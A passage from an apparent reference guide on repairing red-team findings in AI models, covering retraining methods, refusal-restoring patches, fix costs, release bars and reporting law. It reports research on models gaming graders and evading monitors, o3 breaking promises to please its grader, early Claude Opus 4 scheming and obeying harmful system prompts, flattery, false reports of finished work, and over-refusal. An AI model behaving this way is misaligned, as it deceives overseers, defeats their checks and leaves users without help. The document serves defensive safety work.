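| Variants of the finding, with the desired answers | Questions about many stains and surfaces, each answered with one product and a warning not to add the other | The fix works only on the recorded prompts |
| Harmless look-alikes, answered normally | A customer asks whether the two products are safe together, or which one suits a steel sink | The assistant refuses to discuss the products |
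| Ordinary conversations | Orders, deliveries and refunds | The assistant gets worse at its main job |

The desired answer is often a safe and useful one rather than a refusal. If a model gives a customer dangerous advice on cleaning a stained floor, training it to refuse such questions would leave the customer without the help they need. If a jailbreak gets the model to help with a weapon, the right answer is usually a refusal, however the attacker has disguised the request.

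Hajra and colleagues found that varied examples repair more than similar ones, so the shop shouldn't just paraphrase one question a thousand times. It should also keep some variants out of the training set, because testing the model on prompts it was trained on would prove little.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a prompt paired with the desired answer. If the model gives that answer with probability p, training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, which is large when p is small. The method is simple and needs no examples of bad answers. It makes the bad advice rarer only by making the good answer more likely.

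Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. A red-team finding suits this method well, since the tester has already recorded the worse answer. In direct preference optimisation, a common version from 2023, the developer keeps a copy of the old model for comparison and minimises

−log σ(β × [(log p_new(good) − log p_old(good)) − (log p_new(bad) − log p_old(bad))])

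Here σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets measures how much further the new model has moved towards the good answer than towards the bad one. The setting β controls how close the new model stays to the old one. If the shop's two answers differ only in whether they add the second product, training concentrates on that difference.

Reinforcement learning against an automated attacker doesn't require a fixed list of prompts. The attacker is rewarded for successful attacks, so as the model learns to resist one kind, the attacker has to find another, and the training data changes. Google has trained Gemini this way, and OpenAI has done the same with its browser agent.

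This method depends heavily on the grader, the program that scores each answer. If the reward counts only resistance, a model that refuses everything gets the highest score. A subtler problem arises when the grader misses some failures. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, and deleted that set after training. This prevented cheating, sometimes even cheating the monitors had missed, though the researchers tested only small models and simple monitors.

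The shop would face the same risk if it used its output filter as the grader. The model could learn to word the dangerous advice so that it passes the filter, which would weaken both safeguards.

### What a retraining run costs

Training data costs the shop less than it costs a developer worried about weapons, because anyone who knows which cleaning products react can check a few hundred answers, but only specialists can tell whether an answer about a pathogen gives too much away.

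Published figures for computation cover an enormous range.

| Run | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to a small Llama 2 model that had lost some of its refusals | 1 example, repeated 10 times | About a minute on one graphics processor (GPU) |
| Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, in a small open model | 51,200 answers | Not given |
| Full reinforcement learning of Beam, a large open-weight model | More than 100 million answers | 4 weeks on 10,500 GPUs |

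The last row comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If all those processors ran throughout, the run took about 7 million GPU-hours. The run was meant to improve the model's coding and reasoning, so the figure indicates how much compute it takes to repeat a whole stage of post-training but is a poor guide to fixing one fault. No leading developer appears to have published the full cost of repairing a single finding, including staff time and testing. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT‑Red with its largest post-training runs but gave no absolute number.

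Testing can cost more than a small training run. Results for the old weights may not hold for the new ones, so the developer has to repeat at least some of the tests that the old model passed. For Beam, Reflection AI lists safety tests on biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, prompt injection and child safety, along with outside tests by Gray Swan and the security company Irregular. Capability tests come on top of these. The shop has less to check, but it would still need its 3,000 or so clean answers.

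The new model then has to replace the old one. Developers often compress a model's weights before serving it, and Beam also comes with a smaller helper model that speeds it up by predicting its next words. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the compression and may have to retrain the helper. Business customers who tuned their prompts to the old version have to test them again.

Retraining and testing take time, and the fault remains in the meantime unless another safeguard covers it. Much of the testing takes as much work for one repair as for twenty, so developers have a reason to save up findings and fix them together. This is fine for a minor fault, such as writing a rude poem, but when the fault is dangerous, a filter or instruction has to contain it for longer.

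### What small runs can achieve

In an early and influential experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) mixed a few hundred safety examples into the data used to teach small Llama models to follow instructions. These examples made up only about 3 percent of the mixture, yet the models became much safer with little loss of ability. With too many, the models began refusing harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The models had received little safety training beforehand, so they had a lot of room to improve. A current model already refuses most straightforward harmful requests, and its remaining faults are likely to be harder to remove.

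Microsoft repaired its Phi‑3 models in repeated break-fix cycles (Haider and colleagues, 2024). After each attack, the developers collected safety data based on the red team's findings, trained the models on it using supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and ran benchmarks. Over several rounds, the models improved on a range of safety benchmarks. This supports repeating the cycle, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fixing any one finding.

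Both projects trained mainly on the kinds of harm they wanted to prevent. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI instead rewarded broader traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. Across more than 50 benchmarks, the trained model did broadly better than one that had received the same amount of computation without this training, and the gains extended beyond the fields the training covered. OpenAI adds that they persisted under adversarial pressure.

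OpenAI hasn't released the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and reproduced the main results on GPT‑OSS‑20B, a small open OpenAI model. Their run had 100 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The total of 51,200 answers was about a two-thousandth of the number in Beam's full run. The same approach worked much less well on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve those models and that newer models have less room for improvement. Developers therefore can't assume that training that fixed one model will fix another.

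### Restoring safety lost in customer fine-tuning

Some of the cheapest repairs address a narrower problem, in which a model refuses fewer harmful requests after a company fine-tunes it for its own purposes. This can happen even when the training data is harmless. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT‑4.1 to write database queries. The model answered none of their harmful test requests before this training and 12.4 percent of them afterwards.

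Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. As a model reads a prompt, each layer holds a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The refusal direction is the average point for harmful prompts minus the average point for harmless ones. Pushing the model's internal state along this direction makes the model refuse, while removing the state's component along it makes the model comply. In all three model families they examined, ordinary fine-tuning gradually turned the direction away from its starting position, most sharply during the first pass through the data.

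Du and colleagues reduced the drift by adding a penalty to the training. The penalty measures how far each example's internal state has moved along the original refusal direction, and the developer sets its weight, α. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models typically kept more of their refusals and learned the new task just as well. With α at 1 or 2, they became safer still but learned the task less well.

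If the company has already fine-tuned the model, it can try to patch it. Zhang and colleagues began with 256 refusals of harmful requests and searched for the one that would best restore the original behaviour without disturbing the new skill. They chose a polite refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, then trained each damaged model on that single example ten times.

The patch worked even on models that had been deliberately made unsafe. Training on 100 harmful examples had raised the share of harmful requests answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 1.5 to 95.5 percent, and the patch reduced it to zero. For a damaged Mistral model, the patch reduced the share from 98.5 to 16.4 percent, compared with 23.6 percent before the damage. Most of the improvement came from restoring each model's original safety. The patch also had little effect on task scores, whereas adding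 more safety examples reduced them noticeably and barely improved safety.

One example can have such a large effect because different refusals change the weights in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues split the weight change that training on a single refusal would make into separate directions, ordered by size. The 20 largest directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the total squared size, depending on the model. These directions closely matched those from a large batch of refusals and were almost opposite to the changes that harmful training had made.

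Two other repairs need no new training run on the damaged model. *HyperSafe* by Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a side network, about 3 to 4 percent of the model's size, that scores each prompt from the model's internal states. Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal. A second network generates the side network's weights, based on how the damaged model processes a few sample prompts. This generator must first be trained on other fine-tuned models, but after that each new model needs only one pass through it.

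In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) calculate a change to the model's weights instead of learning it through training. They extract a safety direction from the original model and package it as a small file that the operator can load or remove. One file works for many models descended from the same original model.

| Repair | Change to the fine-tuned model | Reported result | Main weakness |
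|---|---|---|---|
| Single-example patch | Brief training on one refusal | Harmful answers fall to the original level or below | Restores lost refusals and may not add new ones |
| HyperSafe | None, since a side network does the work | Harmful answers fall from 19–31% to below 1% | Judges only the prompt |
| Safety Direction Adapter | A removable patch to the weights | Recovers about 55% of the lost average score on small Llama models and 36% on small Qwen models | On Qwen, more safety comes with more refusals of harmless requests and some loss of ability |

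HyperSafe looks strongest on these figures, but each experiment used different models and tests. It also works like an input filter, so it would let the shop's innocent question through. Han and Takahashi used a more demanding test than the other two. They scored models that strangers had published, with unknown training recipes, on safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. They don't claim that their patch protects against an attacker who adapts to it, and they warn that publishing a safety direction could help people who want to remove refusals.

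This research doesn't show that a single example could fix the shop's assistant. The dangerous advice probably came with the model, in which case there are no lost refusals to restore. Fine-tuning the model on a few thousand support conversations, if the shop's provider allows it, might fix the stain problem, but the research suggests it could also make the assistant more willing to help with something much worse. The shop would need to test requests unrelated to cleaning.

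### Over-refusal, lost skills and narrow repairs

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* found excessive refusals in small models, and developers still have to balance refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones, so nearly one harmless request in five doesn't get a straightforward answer. Such tests often use harmless requests that look suspicious, so ordinary customers would probably get straightforward answers more often. But a developer who retrains only on attacks has no reason to expect compliance with harmless requests to improve.

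If retraining removed all 30 dangerous answers a month but made the shop's assistant turn away 5 percent of the 2,000 customers who ask about stains, 100 people would leave without help. The shop might accept that given the harm the mixture can do, but it would be too many people to turn away just to prevent a rude poem.

Lost skills are harder to notice, because training on one subject can weaken skills in unrelated ones. Han and Takahashi compared eight public variants of a small Llama model, most of them fine-tunes, with the official version. The variants scored an average of 9.5 points lower on knowledge and reasoning. Most were made for purposes other than safety, such as calling software tools, so the figure isn't an estimate for safety training. Some safety methods do measurably reduce other skills, however. One of the older methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on GPT‑4.1 cut harmful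 answers from 12.4 to 3.9 percent, but lowered a general knowledge score from 86.4 to 84.3.

A repair can also be too narrow. When Zhang and colleagues patched a damaged Llama 2 model with a refusal about malware, it still answered 16.4 percent of harmful requests across all topics. With a refusal about financial advice, the rate was 15.2 percent, and with two of the three general refusals it was zero. A red-team finding is usually specific, so the first examples that come to mind may generalise worst.

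Training data can also be too narrow in the form of its answers. Aliev and colleagues cite research which found that a model's safety can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. Training on short refusals may teach a model little more than how to begin a refusal. An attack that gets the model past that opening could still trigger the old behaviour.

### Unexpected spread of traits

The goblins described earlier spread from one optional personality into the rest of ChatGPT because of a reward that nobody had intended for general use. Similarly, suppose one answer in ten is curt, and curt answers score slightly better, so that each step of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of curtness by 1.1. After 10 steps, 22 percent of answers are curt, and after 50 steps, 93 percent are, although the developer never decided to reward curtness. If most of the training prompts are attacks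 and the best answers are brief refusals, the model could easily become colder with everyone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

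Neither work gives much reason to worry about a small safety fine-tune. A few hundred examples about cleaning products put little pressure on a model to find a strategy that works everywhere, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't give the model a reward score to pursue. The prediction matters more for a developer who runs reinforcement learning against attacks on hundreds of topics. The developer needs that variety for the fix to cover variants of the attack, but it could also favour a model that works out what the grader rewards.

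Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured that tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the copies behaved differently, the model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader.

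The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a long reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. For an early version, the copy whose grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other copy. For a late version, the rates were 87 and 9 percent. On coding tasks too, later versions more often followed what the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

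These models had received no safety training, and the run was far larger than one needed to fix a single finding. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small fine-tune makes a model please its grader. It is still relevant because developers apply small fine-tunes to models that have already been through long runs like this one. Such a model may learn only that graders disapprove of a certain answer in situations that look like training. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. The shop could get perfect results on test questions that resemble its training set, but much less improvement with real customers.

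The documents in the experiment described what other people wanted instead of demonstrating good answers, yet they produced a 78-percentage-point change in how often a late version of o3 broke its word. A fine-tune can thus strongly affect behaviour that its examples never directly show.

Training on a narrow topic can change a model's behaviour in other areas, for better or worse. OpenAI points to research in which training models on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, made them misbehave more widely. OpenAI's own work on beneficial traits relied on the same kind of generalisation to improve models. A developer who retrains a model to fix one finding should therefore check for both improvements and new problems well outside the topic of the repair.

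### Claude Opus 4's missing data

While developing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that a lot can depend on one set of training examples. The model's May 2025 system card reports that many early versions were too willing to obey harmful system prompts. When instructed, they would help with clearly dangerous projects, including planning terrorist attacks. The requests covered more than one subject, but they all came with the authority of a system prompt.

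Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to prevent this problem. After restoring the data and training further, it considered the problem largely solved in the released model.

The missing data may also have contributed to a second finding. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that, when told to pursue a goal no matter what, it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed this partly to the test's extreme instructions and partly to the same gap in training, and was confident the results didn't apply to the version it planned to release. If Anthropic was right, two findings that looked quite different shared a cause, and one repair fixed much of both problems.

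The case is unusually favourable to retraining. Anthropic already had the right data and hadn't yet released the model, so it could fix the problem during normal development. Most developers who receive a finding have to create the data, and their customers are already using the model. An outsider can't tell from the card how much of the improvement came from the restored data rather than the other training.

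### Findings that only retraining can fix

The shop's fault isn't among them, because its dangerous answers have recognisable content that an output filter can look for. Filters are much less useful against a disposition, meaning a tendency that appears across many subjects. Early versions of Opus 4 deferred to harmful instructions on many topics, and the withdrawn GPT‑4o flattered people about whatever they brought up. A filter could block the worst cases, but someone who wants honest comments on a business plan gains nothing if an error message replaces the flattery. An instruction can reduce such a tendency, but it sometimes makes the model's manner colder and has no effect where it is absent, so a lasting repair requires changing the weights.

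Filters can't recognise some behaviour from the text alone. For example, an agent may report that it has tested some software when it hasn't. The false report can have exactly the same words as a true one, so a filter that reads only the report can't tell them apart. Checking the agent's logs may help, if they are complete. In training, the developer can set tasks whose outcome it already knows and reward honest reports. This works only as well as the developer's checks, because the model can learn to cheat on anything they don't cover. Training can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests written in codes that the filter can't read.

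The case for retraining is clearest for open-weight models, because their users can leave out every other safeguard. Retraining before publishing the next version protects people who use the new model without modifying it, but does little against someone willing to fine-tune it again. In the Llama 3 experiment, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples removed nearly all of the model's refusals. If such a person could use a finding to cause a catastrophe, retraining the refusals isn't enough, and the developer has to consider whether to publish the next weights at all.

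## Choosing the fix by severity and cost

Every fix costs money, takes time to deploy and fails to prevent some of the harm. A cheap fix that works tonight may be better than a thorough one that takes a month, depending on how much harm the fault does in the meantime.

### The cost rule

A developer can compare fixes by expressing all their costs in dollars and adding them up over a fixed period:

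Total cost = price of the fix + cost of false positives + H × (days unprotected + later days × share of harm remaining)

H is the harm the developer expects per day if it does nothing. The price includes staff time, computation and testing. The expression in brackets converts partial protection into days of full harm. If a fix goes live after 10 days and then lets through a quarter of the harm for 80 days, the expression equals 10 + 80 × 0.25, or 30 days of full harm.

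The shop can estimate H from its earlier figures. Three cases of toxic gas a month is about one every ten days. If the average case does $20,000 of harm (an invented figure), H is about $2,000 a day. Any price for a case of gas poisoning is debatable, but the best fix often stays the same across a wide range of prices.

### A worked example over 180 days

Suppose a larger company runs its own model and wants to fix a finding. All the figures in this table are invented.

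| Option | Price | Live after | Harm remaining | False positives | Total over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | – | 100% | $0 | 180H |
| Prompt change | $5,000 | 1 day | 60% | $0 | $5,000 + 108.4H |
| Filter | $60,000 | 5 days | 10% | $2,000 a day | $410,000 + 22.5H |
| Fine-tune | $600,000 | 30 days | 20% | $0 | $600,000 + 60H |
| Filter plus fine-tune | $660,000 | 5 days for the filter, 30 for the fine-tune | 10%, then 2% from day 30 | $2,000 a day | $1,010,000 + 10.5H |

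The filter's false positives cost $350,000 over the 175 days it runs, almost six times the filter's price. With both fixes, the company has 5 days of full harm, 25 days at 10 percent and 150 days at 2 percent, which add up to the equivalent of 10.5 days of full harm. The 2 percent figure holds only if the filter and the fine-tune don't tend to fail on the same prompts.

The company finds the point where one option becomes cheaper than another by setting their total costs equal. For the prompt change and the filter, 5,000 + 108.4H = 410,000 + 22.5H, so H is 405,000 / 85.9, or about $4,700 a day. The same calculation for the other neighbouring pairs gives about $70 a day (5,000 / 71.6) and $50,000 a day (600,000 / 12).

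| Expected harm per day | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about $70 | Do nothing |
| About $70 to $4,700 | Prompt change |
| About $4,700 to $50,000 | Filter |
| Above $50,000 | Filter plus fine-tune |

Fine-tuning alone is never the best choice in this example, because the filter costs less and leaves less harm. This holds even though the example favours fine-tuning by assuming it causes no unnecessary refusals.

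A rough estimate of H is enough, because the two best options cost almost the same near a threshold. A tenfold error matters more. If the company thinks H is $1,000 when it is $10,000, it will choose the prompt change, at a total cost of $1,089,000, compared with $635,000 for the filter.

The other assumptions deserve as much attention as H. Halving the cost of false positives lowers the filter's threshold from $4,700 to about $2,700 a day. A longer period favors the fine-tune, because the company pays for training once but for false positives every day. Over two years, the fine-tune alone is cheapest when H is between about $2,200 and $9,800. Few models stay in use that long, though, and the company would have to repeat the training on each replacement.

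Sharing the cost changes the result even more. If ten findings share one fine-tune equally, the cost per finding is $60,000. Fine-tuning alone is then the best choice between about $1,100 and $8,300 a day, and the combination is best above that. The filter alone is never best. This supports batching findings into one fine-tune, as long as waiting doesn't delay it much past day 30.

The shop would pay far less. Suppose its new line in the system prompt cuts the harm from $2,000 to $200 a day. An output filter might cost $3,000 to set up and $7 a day in lost sales, or about $4,200 over the rest of the 180 days. If the filter caught nine tenths of the remaining bad answers, it would prevent about $32,000 of harm, and it would still be worth buying if it caught only a fifth of them.

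### When the filter misses most of the harm

Filters work poorly against faults such as flattery or false reports of finished work, which have no recognisable wording. If the company's filter missed 90 percent of the harm instead of 10 percent, its total would rise to $410,000 + 162.5H, which is worse than the prompt change at any value of H. Among the single fixes, the fine-tune would then beat the prompt change once H exceeded 595,000 / 48.4, or about $12,300 a day.

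The company can do better by changing the prompt first and fine-tuning the model meanwhile. Even if the new instruction adds nothing once the fine-tune is live, the total is $605,000 + 48.4H. This is less than the total for the prompt change alone when H is above $10,000 a day, and less than the total for the fine-tune alone when H is above about $430 a day. A company that has decided to retrain should therefore almost always use a temporary fix while it waits.

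### Harms that don't fit the sum

The rule works well for frequent, moderate harms, which a developer can count, but badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-million chance each day of contributing to a $10 billion disaster. H is then $10,000, and a filter is the better choice in the example. If the chance is one in 100,000, H is $100,000 and the company should buy both fixes. The company can't tell these two cases apart from experience. After 180 days without a disaster, the daily chance could still be as high as 1.7 percent under the 3/n bound, which would make H about $167 million.

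Averaging also equates a steady loss of $10,000 a day with a tiny chance of losing $10 billion. A large company can absorb the steady loss, but the disaster could bankrupt it and leave the victims without compensation.

Even the ordinary rate is hard to estimate for deliberate attacks. A developer rarely knows how many people have a jailbreak and intend to use it, whereas the shop knows how many customers ask about stains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. This is evidence that dangerous attackers exist, but not of how often they try or succeed. The rate can also rise suddenly if someone publishes the technique.

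*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol resisted them. A low cost means more people could attack, but it can't be converted into a number of attacks per day. Attackers can also switch from a strong model to a weak one, so fixing one company's model may reduce the harm done with that model by more than it reduces total harm.

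The calculation also gives the wrong answer when the company paying for the fix bears only part of the harm. Suppose H is $30,000 a day, but the company bears only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it uses $3,000 for H, it will choose the prompt change instead of the filter. Total harm over the 180 days will then be about $3.3 million instead of $0.7 million, and most of it will fall on other people.

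Liability law affects how much of the harm a developer bears. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI backed away after a public backlash. Such a limit would lower the H a purely self-interested developer uses, without making anyone safer. To choose the fix that is best for everyone, the developer has to count the harm to outsiders in full.

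### Severity bands and release bars

Developers usually respond to these problems by deciding in advance what to do at each level of danger. Severity bands such as Anthropic's CJS levels require only a rough ranking, which is often enough because the thresholds in the example are at least a factor of ten apart. Developers can also base a band on what a jailbreak makes possible, without guessing how many people will use it.

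A release bar is a condition that a model must meet before its developer releases it. Most bars for dangerous abilities depend on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these thresholds are a compromise between thresholds based on risk and thresholds based on training compute. Risk thresholds would measure the right thing, but estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply them reliably. Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger.

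The Forum finds that its members' thresholds for hacking converge on two abilities: greatly helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help. Meta, for example, has a threshold for models that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Many thresholds rely on words such as "significant" or "material", so developers have to judge how much help is too much. The Future of Life Institute likewise found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

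METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets an example threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before training such a model, the developer must be able to protect the weights from most thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers this as an illustration and warns that such measures may not be enough.

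If a red team defeats a safeguard that the release bar requires, the model no longer meets the conditions for its release. The developer then has to restore the protection or restrict the model, even if the burden of the filter's false positives seems large compared with an uncertain estimate of H.

### When to withdraw the model

For ordinary harms, the cost rule also applies to withdrawing the product. The cost is the value customers lose each day. Suppose a product is worth $30,000 a day and causes $100,000 of harm a day (H). Taking it offline for the five days before a filter is ready costs $150,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm. Once the filter is live, the remaining harm and the false positives cost $12,000 a day, which is less than the $30,000 lost by staying offline, so the company should bring the product back.

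If the possible harm is catastrophic, the developer may have no usable value for H. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a different procedure for companies that sign it. They must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add protections and reassess the risk before going ahead.

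The safety margin substitutes for the precision that the cost rule needs. A developer that can't tell whether a jailbreak works once in a thousand attempts or once in a hundred should act as if it works once in a hundred. The developer will sometimes withdraw a model that was safe enough, which is easier to justify when the jailbreak produces help with a biological weapon than when it produces bad cleaning advice.

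### A decision table

The table below is this reference's synthesis, not a published standard. It combines severity, the cause of the fault, and access to the weights, which a company that rents its model usually lacks.

| Severity | Cause | Access to weights | Interim fix | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below critical | Faulty instruction | Not needed | Restore the last good prompt | Reword the instruction |
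| Below critical | Excessive permissions or a software flaw | Not needed | Switch off the tool | Narrow its access or repair the software |
| Low | Fault in the model | Yes | Add a prompt line, or do nothing | Add examples to the next planned training run |
| Low | Fault in the model | No | Add a prompt line, or do nothing | Tell the host and accept what remains |
| Medium or high | Gap in filter coverage | Not needed | Lower the blocking threshold and watch the logs | Retrain the filter |
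| Medium or high | Narrow gap in training | Yes | Add a prompt line at once | Add a filter, and a fine-tune if the harm justifies its price |
| Medium or high | Narrow gap in training | No | Add a prompt line at once | Add an output filter and tell the host |
| Medium or high | General disposition | Yes | Change the prompt or roll back | Retrain more broadly |
| Medium or high | General disposition | No | Change the prompt or use an older version | Switch models, unless the host retrains this one |
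| Critical | Any | Yes, with the weights kept private | Restrict or withdraw the model | Repair the cause, strengthen the other safeguards and reassess before restoring access |
| Critical | Any | No | Switch off the affected feature | Switch models, or wait for a repaired one |
| Critical | Any | Public | Stop offering the download, warn known users and filter hosted copies | Retrain the next version, or keep its weights private |

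The interim fix should stay in place until the lasting one has passed its tests. If the developer removes the prompt line when the new weights go live and the fine-tune turns out to be too narrow, customers will have no protection against the attacks it misses.

A low-severity fault, such as a rude poem, could still justify a prompt change or a place in the next training run if it appears in a million conversations. The cost rule is also still useful for a medium-severity fault whose fine-tune costs $600,000, because the table gives no single answer for that case.

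The shop's finding belongs in the row for a serious, narrow gap in a model whose weights the shop can't change. The shop needs to add the prompt line tonight and an output filter as soon as the filter is ready. It should also tell the model's host, since other shops may be giving customers the same advice. If the prompt line fails its tests, the shop should take the assistant offline until the filter works.

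### How quickly developers promise to act

Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs in its most severe class, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised to notify the appropriate parts of the US government if it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

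This commitment sets no deadline in hours and starts only when Anthropic has confirmed the severity. A slow or overly lenient assessment would therefore delay the response without breaking the commitment. Anthropic's announcement also sets no deadline for less severe findings, which are much more common.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the safety measures that OpenAI published on 18 November for models in research, internal use and public release. OpenAI can stop the output of models still in research within 35 seconds of being instructed to. Stopping a research model affects only OpenAI's own staff, so the figure is little help in estimating how soon the company could withdraw a product with millions of users.

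Outsiders can't easily check how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish how long each company takes to fix jailbreaks. They think this could also provide a basis for compulsory deadlines. CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes a larger role for the government in collecting reports, judging their severity and matching the response to it (CNAS, 2026). It also suggests monthly meetings between AI developers, CAISI and the National Security Agency to track whether attackers or defenders are gaining an advantage.

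Deploying a fix sooner can increase the total harm if it means less testing. At $50,000 of harm a day, deploying the example's filter one day sooner saves about $43,000 after subtracting the cost of the extra false positives. But if the company skipped a day of testing to do this, and the filter then missed 11 percent of the harm instead of 10, the extra harm over the remaining 176 days would be $88,000. For dangerous findings, it is usually better to deploy a crude fix immediately and a tested one later.

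### Legal deadlines for reporting harm

European and Californian rules set deadlines for reporting serious harm, but not for repairing the fault. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026, including by recalling models.

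| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
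| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The developer must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The report must include what the developer has done or intends to do about the incident, so it needs at least a plan for a fix when it reports. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of resolving it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open some questions about which incidents count.

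Most red-team findings don't trigger these deadlines, because nobody has yet come to harm. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

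If one of the shop's customers died after following the assistant's advice, a model developer that had signed the Code would have ten days to report it. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report, because its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, such as warnings about mixing cleaning products.

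The Code puts some time pressure on developers after a finding. They must give independent evaluators access to their models, and they generally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. That six-week limit would leave enough time for the filter and the fine-tune in the worked example, but not for a repeat of all post-training.

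### When a fix requires a new risk assessment

Some fixes create legal duties. Under the EU Code, a developer must update its safety report on a model when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. More post-training can require an update if it changes the model's abilities or tendencies enough. When a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. A serious red-team finding could also require an update, even if the developer hasn't changed the model.

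A broad retraining run is therefore more likely to need a new assessment than a small fine-tune or a filter update. The cost rule should include the assessment because the fault remains while the assessment takes place. If the assessment delayed the fine-tune in the example from day 30 to day 40, the fine-tune's total cost would rise by 8H, or $400,000 at $50,000 of harm a day. An interim filter would avoid most of that extra harm.

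METR's draft, which follows the Code and SB 53, separates light checks from full assessments. The developer runs quick, possibly automated tests after each phase of post-training and before giving the model new tools. The developer repeats the full assessment when the model changes materially. Its most capable models also get a full assessment at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed or one that a stronger model will replace within a month.

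SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a covered model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. These large developers also set the criteria for a substantial modification in their own published frameworks. A developer that sets a high threshold could release many repaired versions without a new report.

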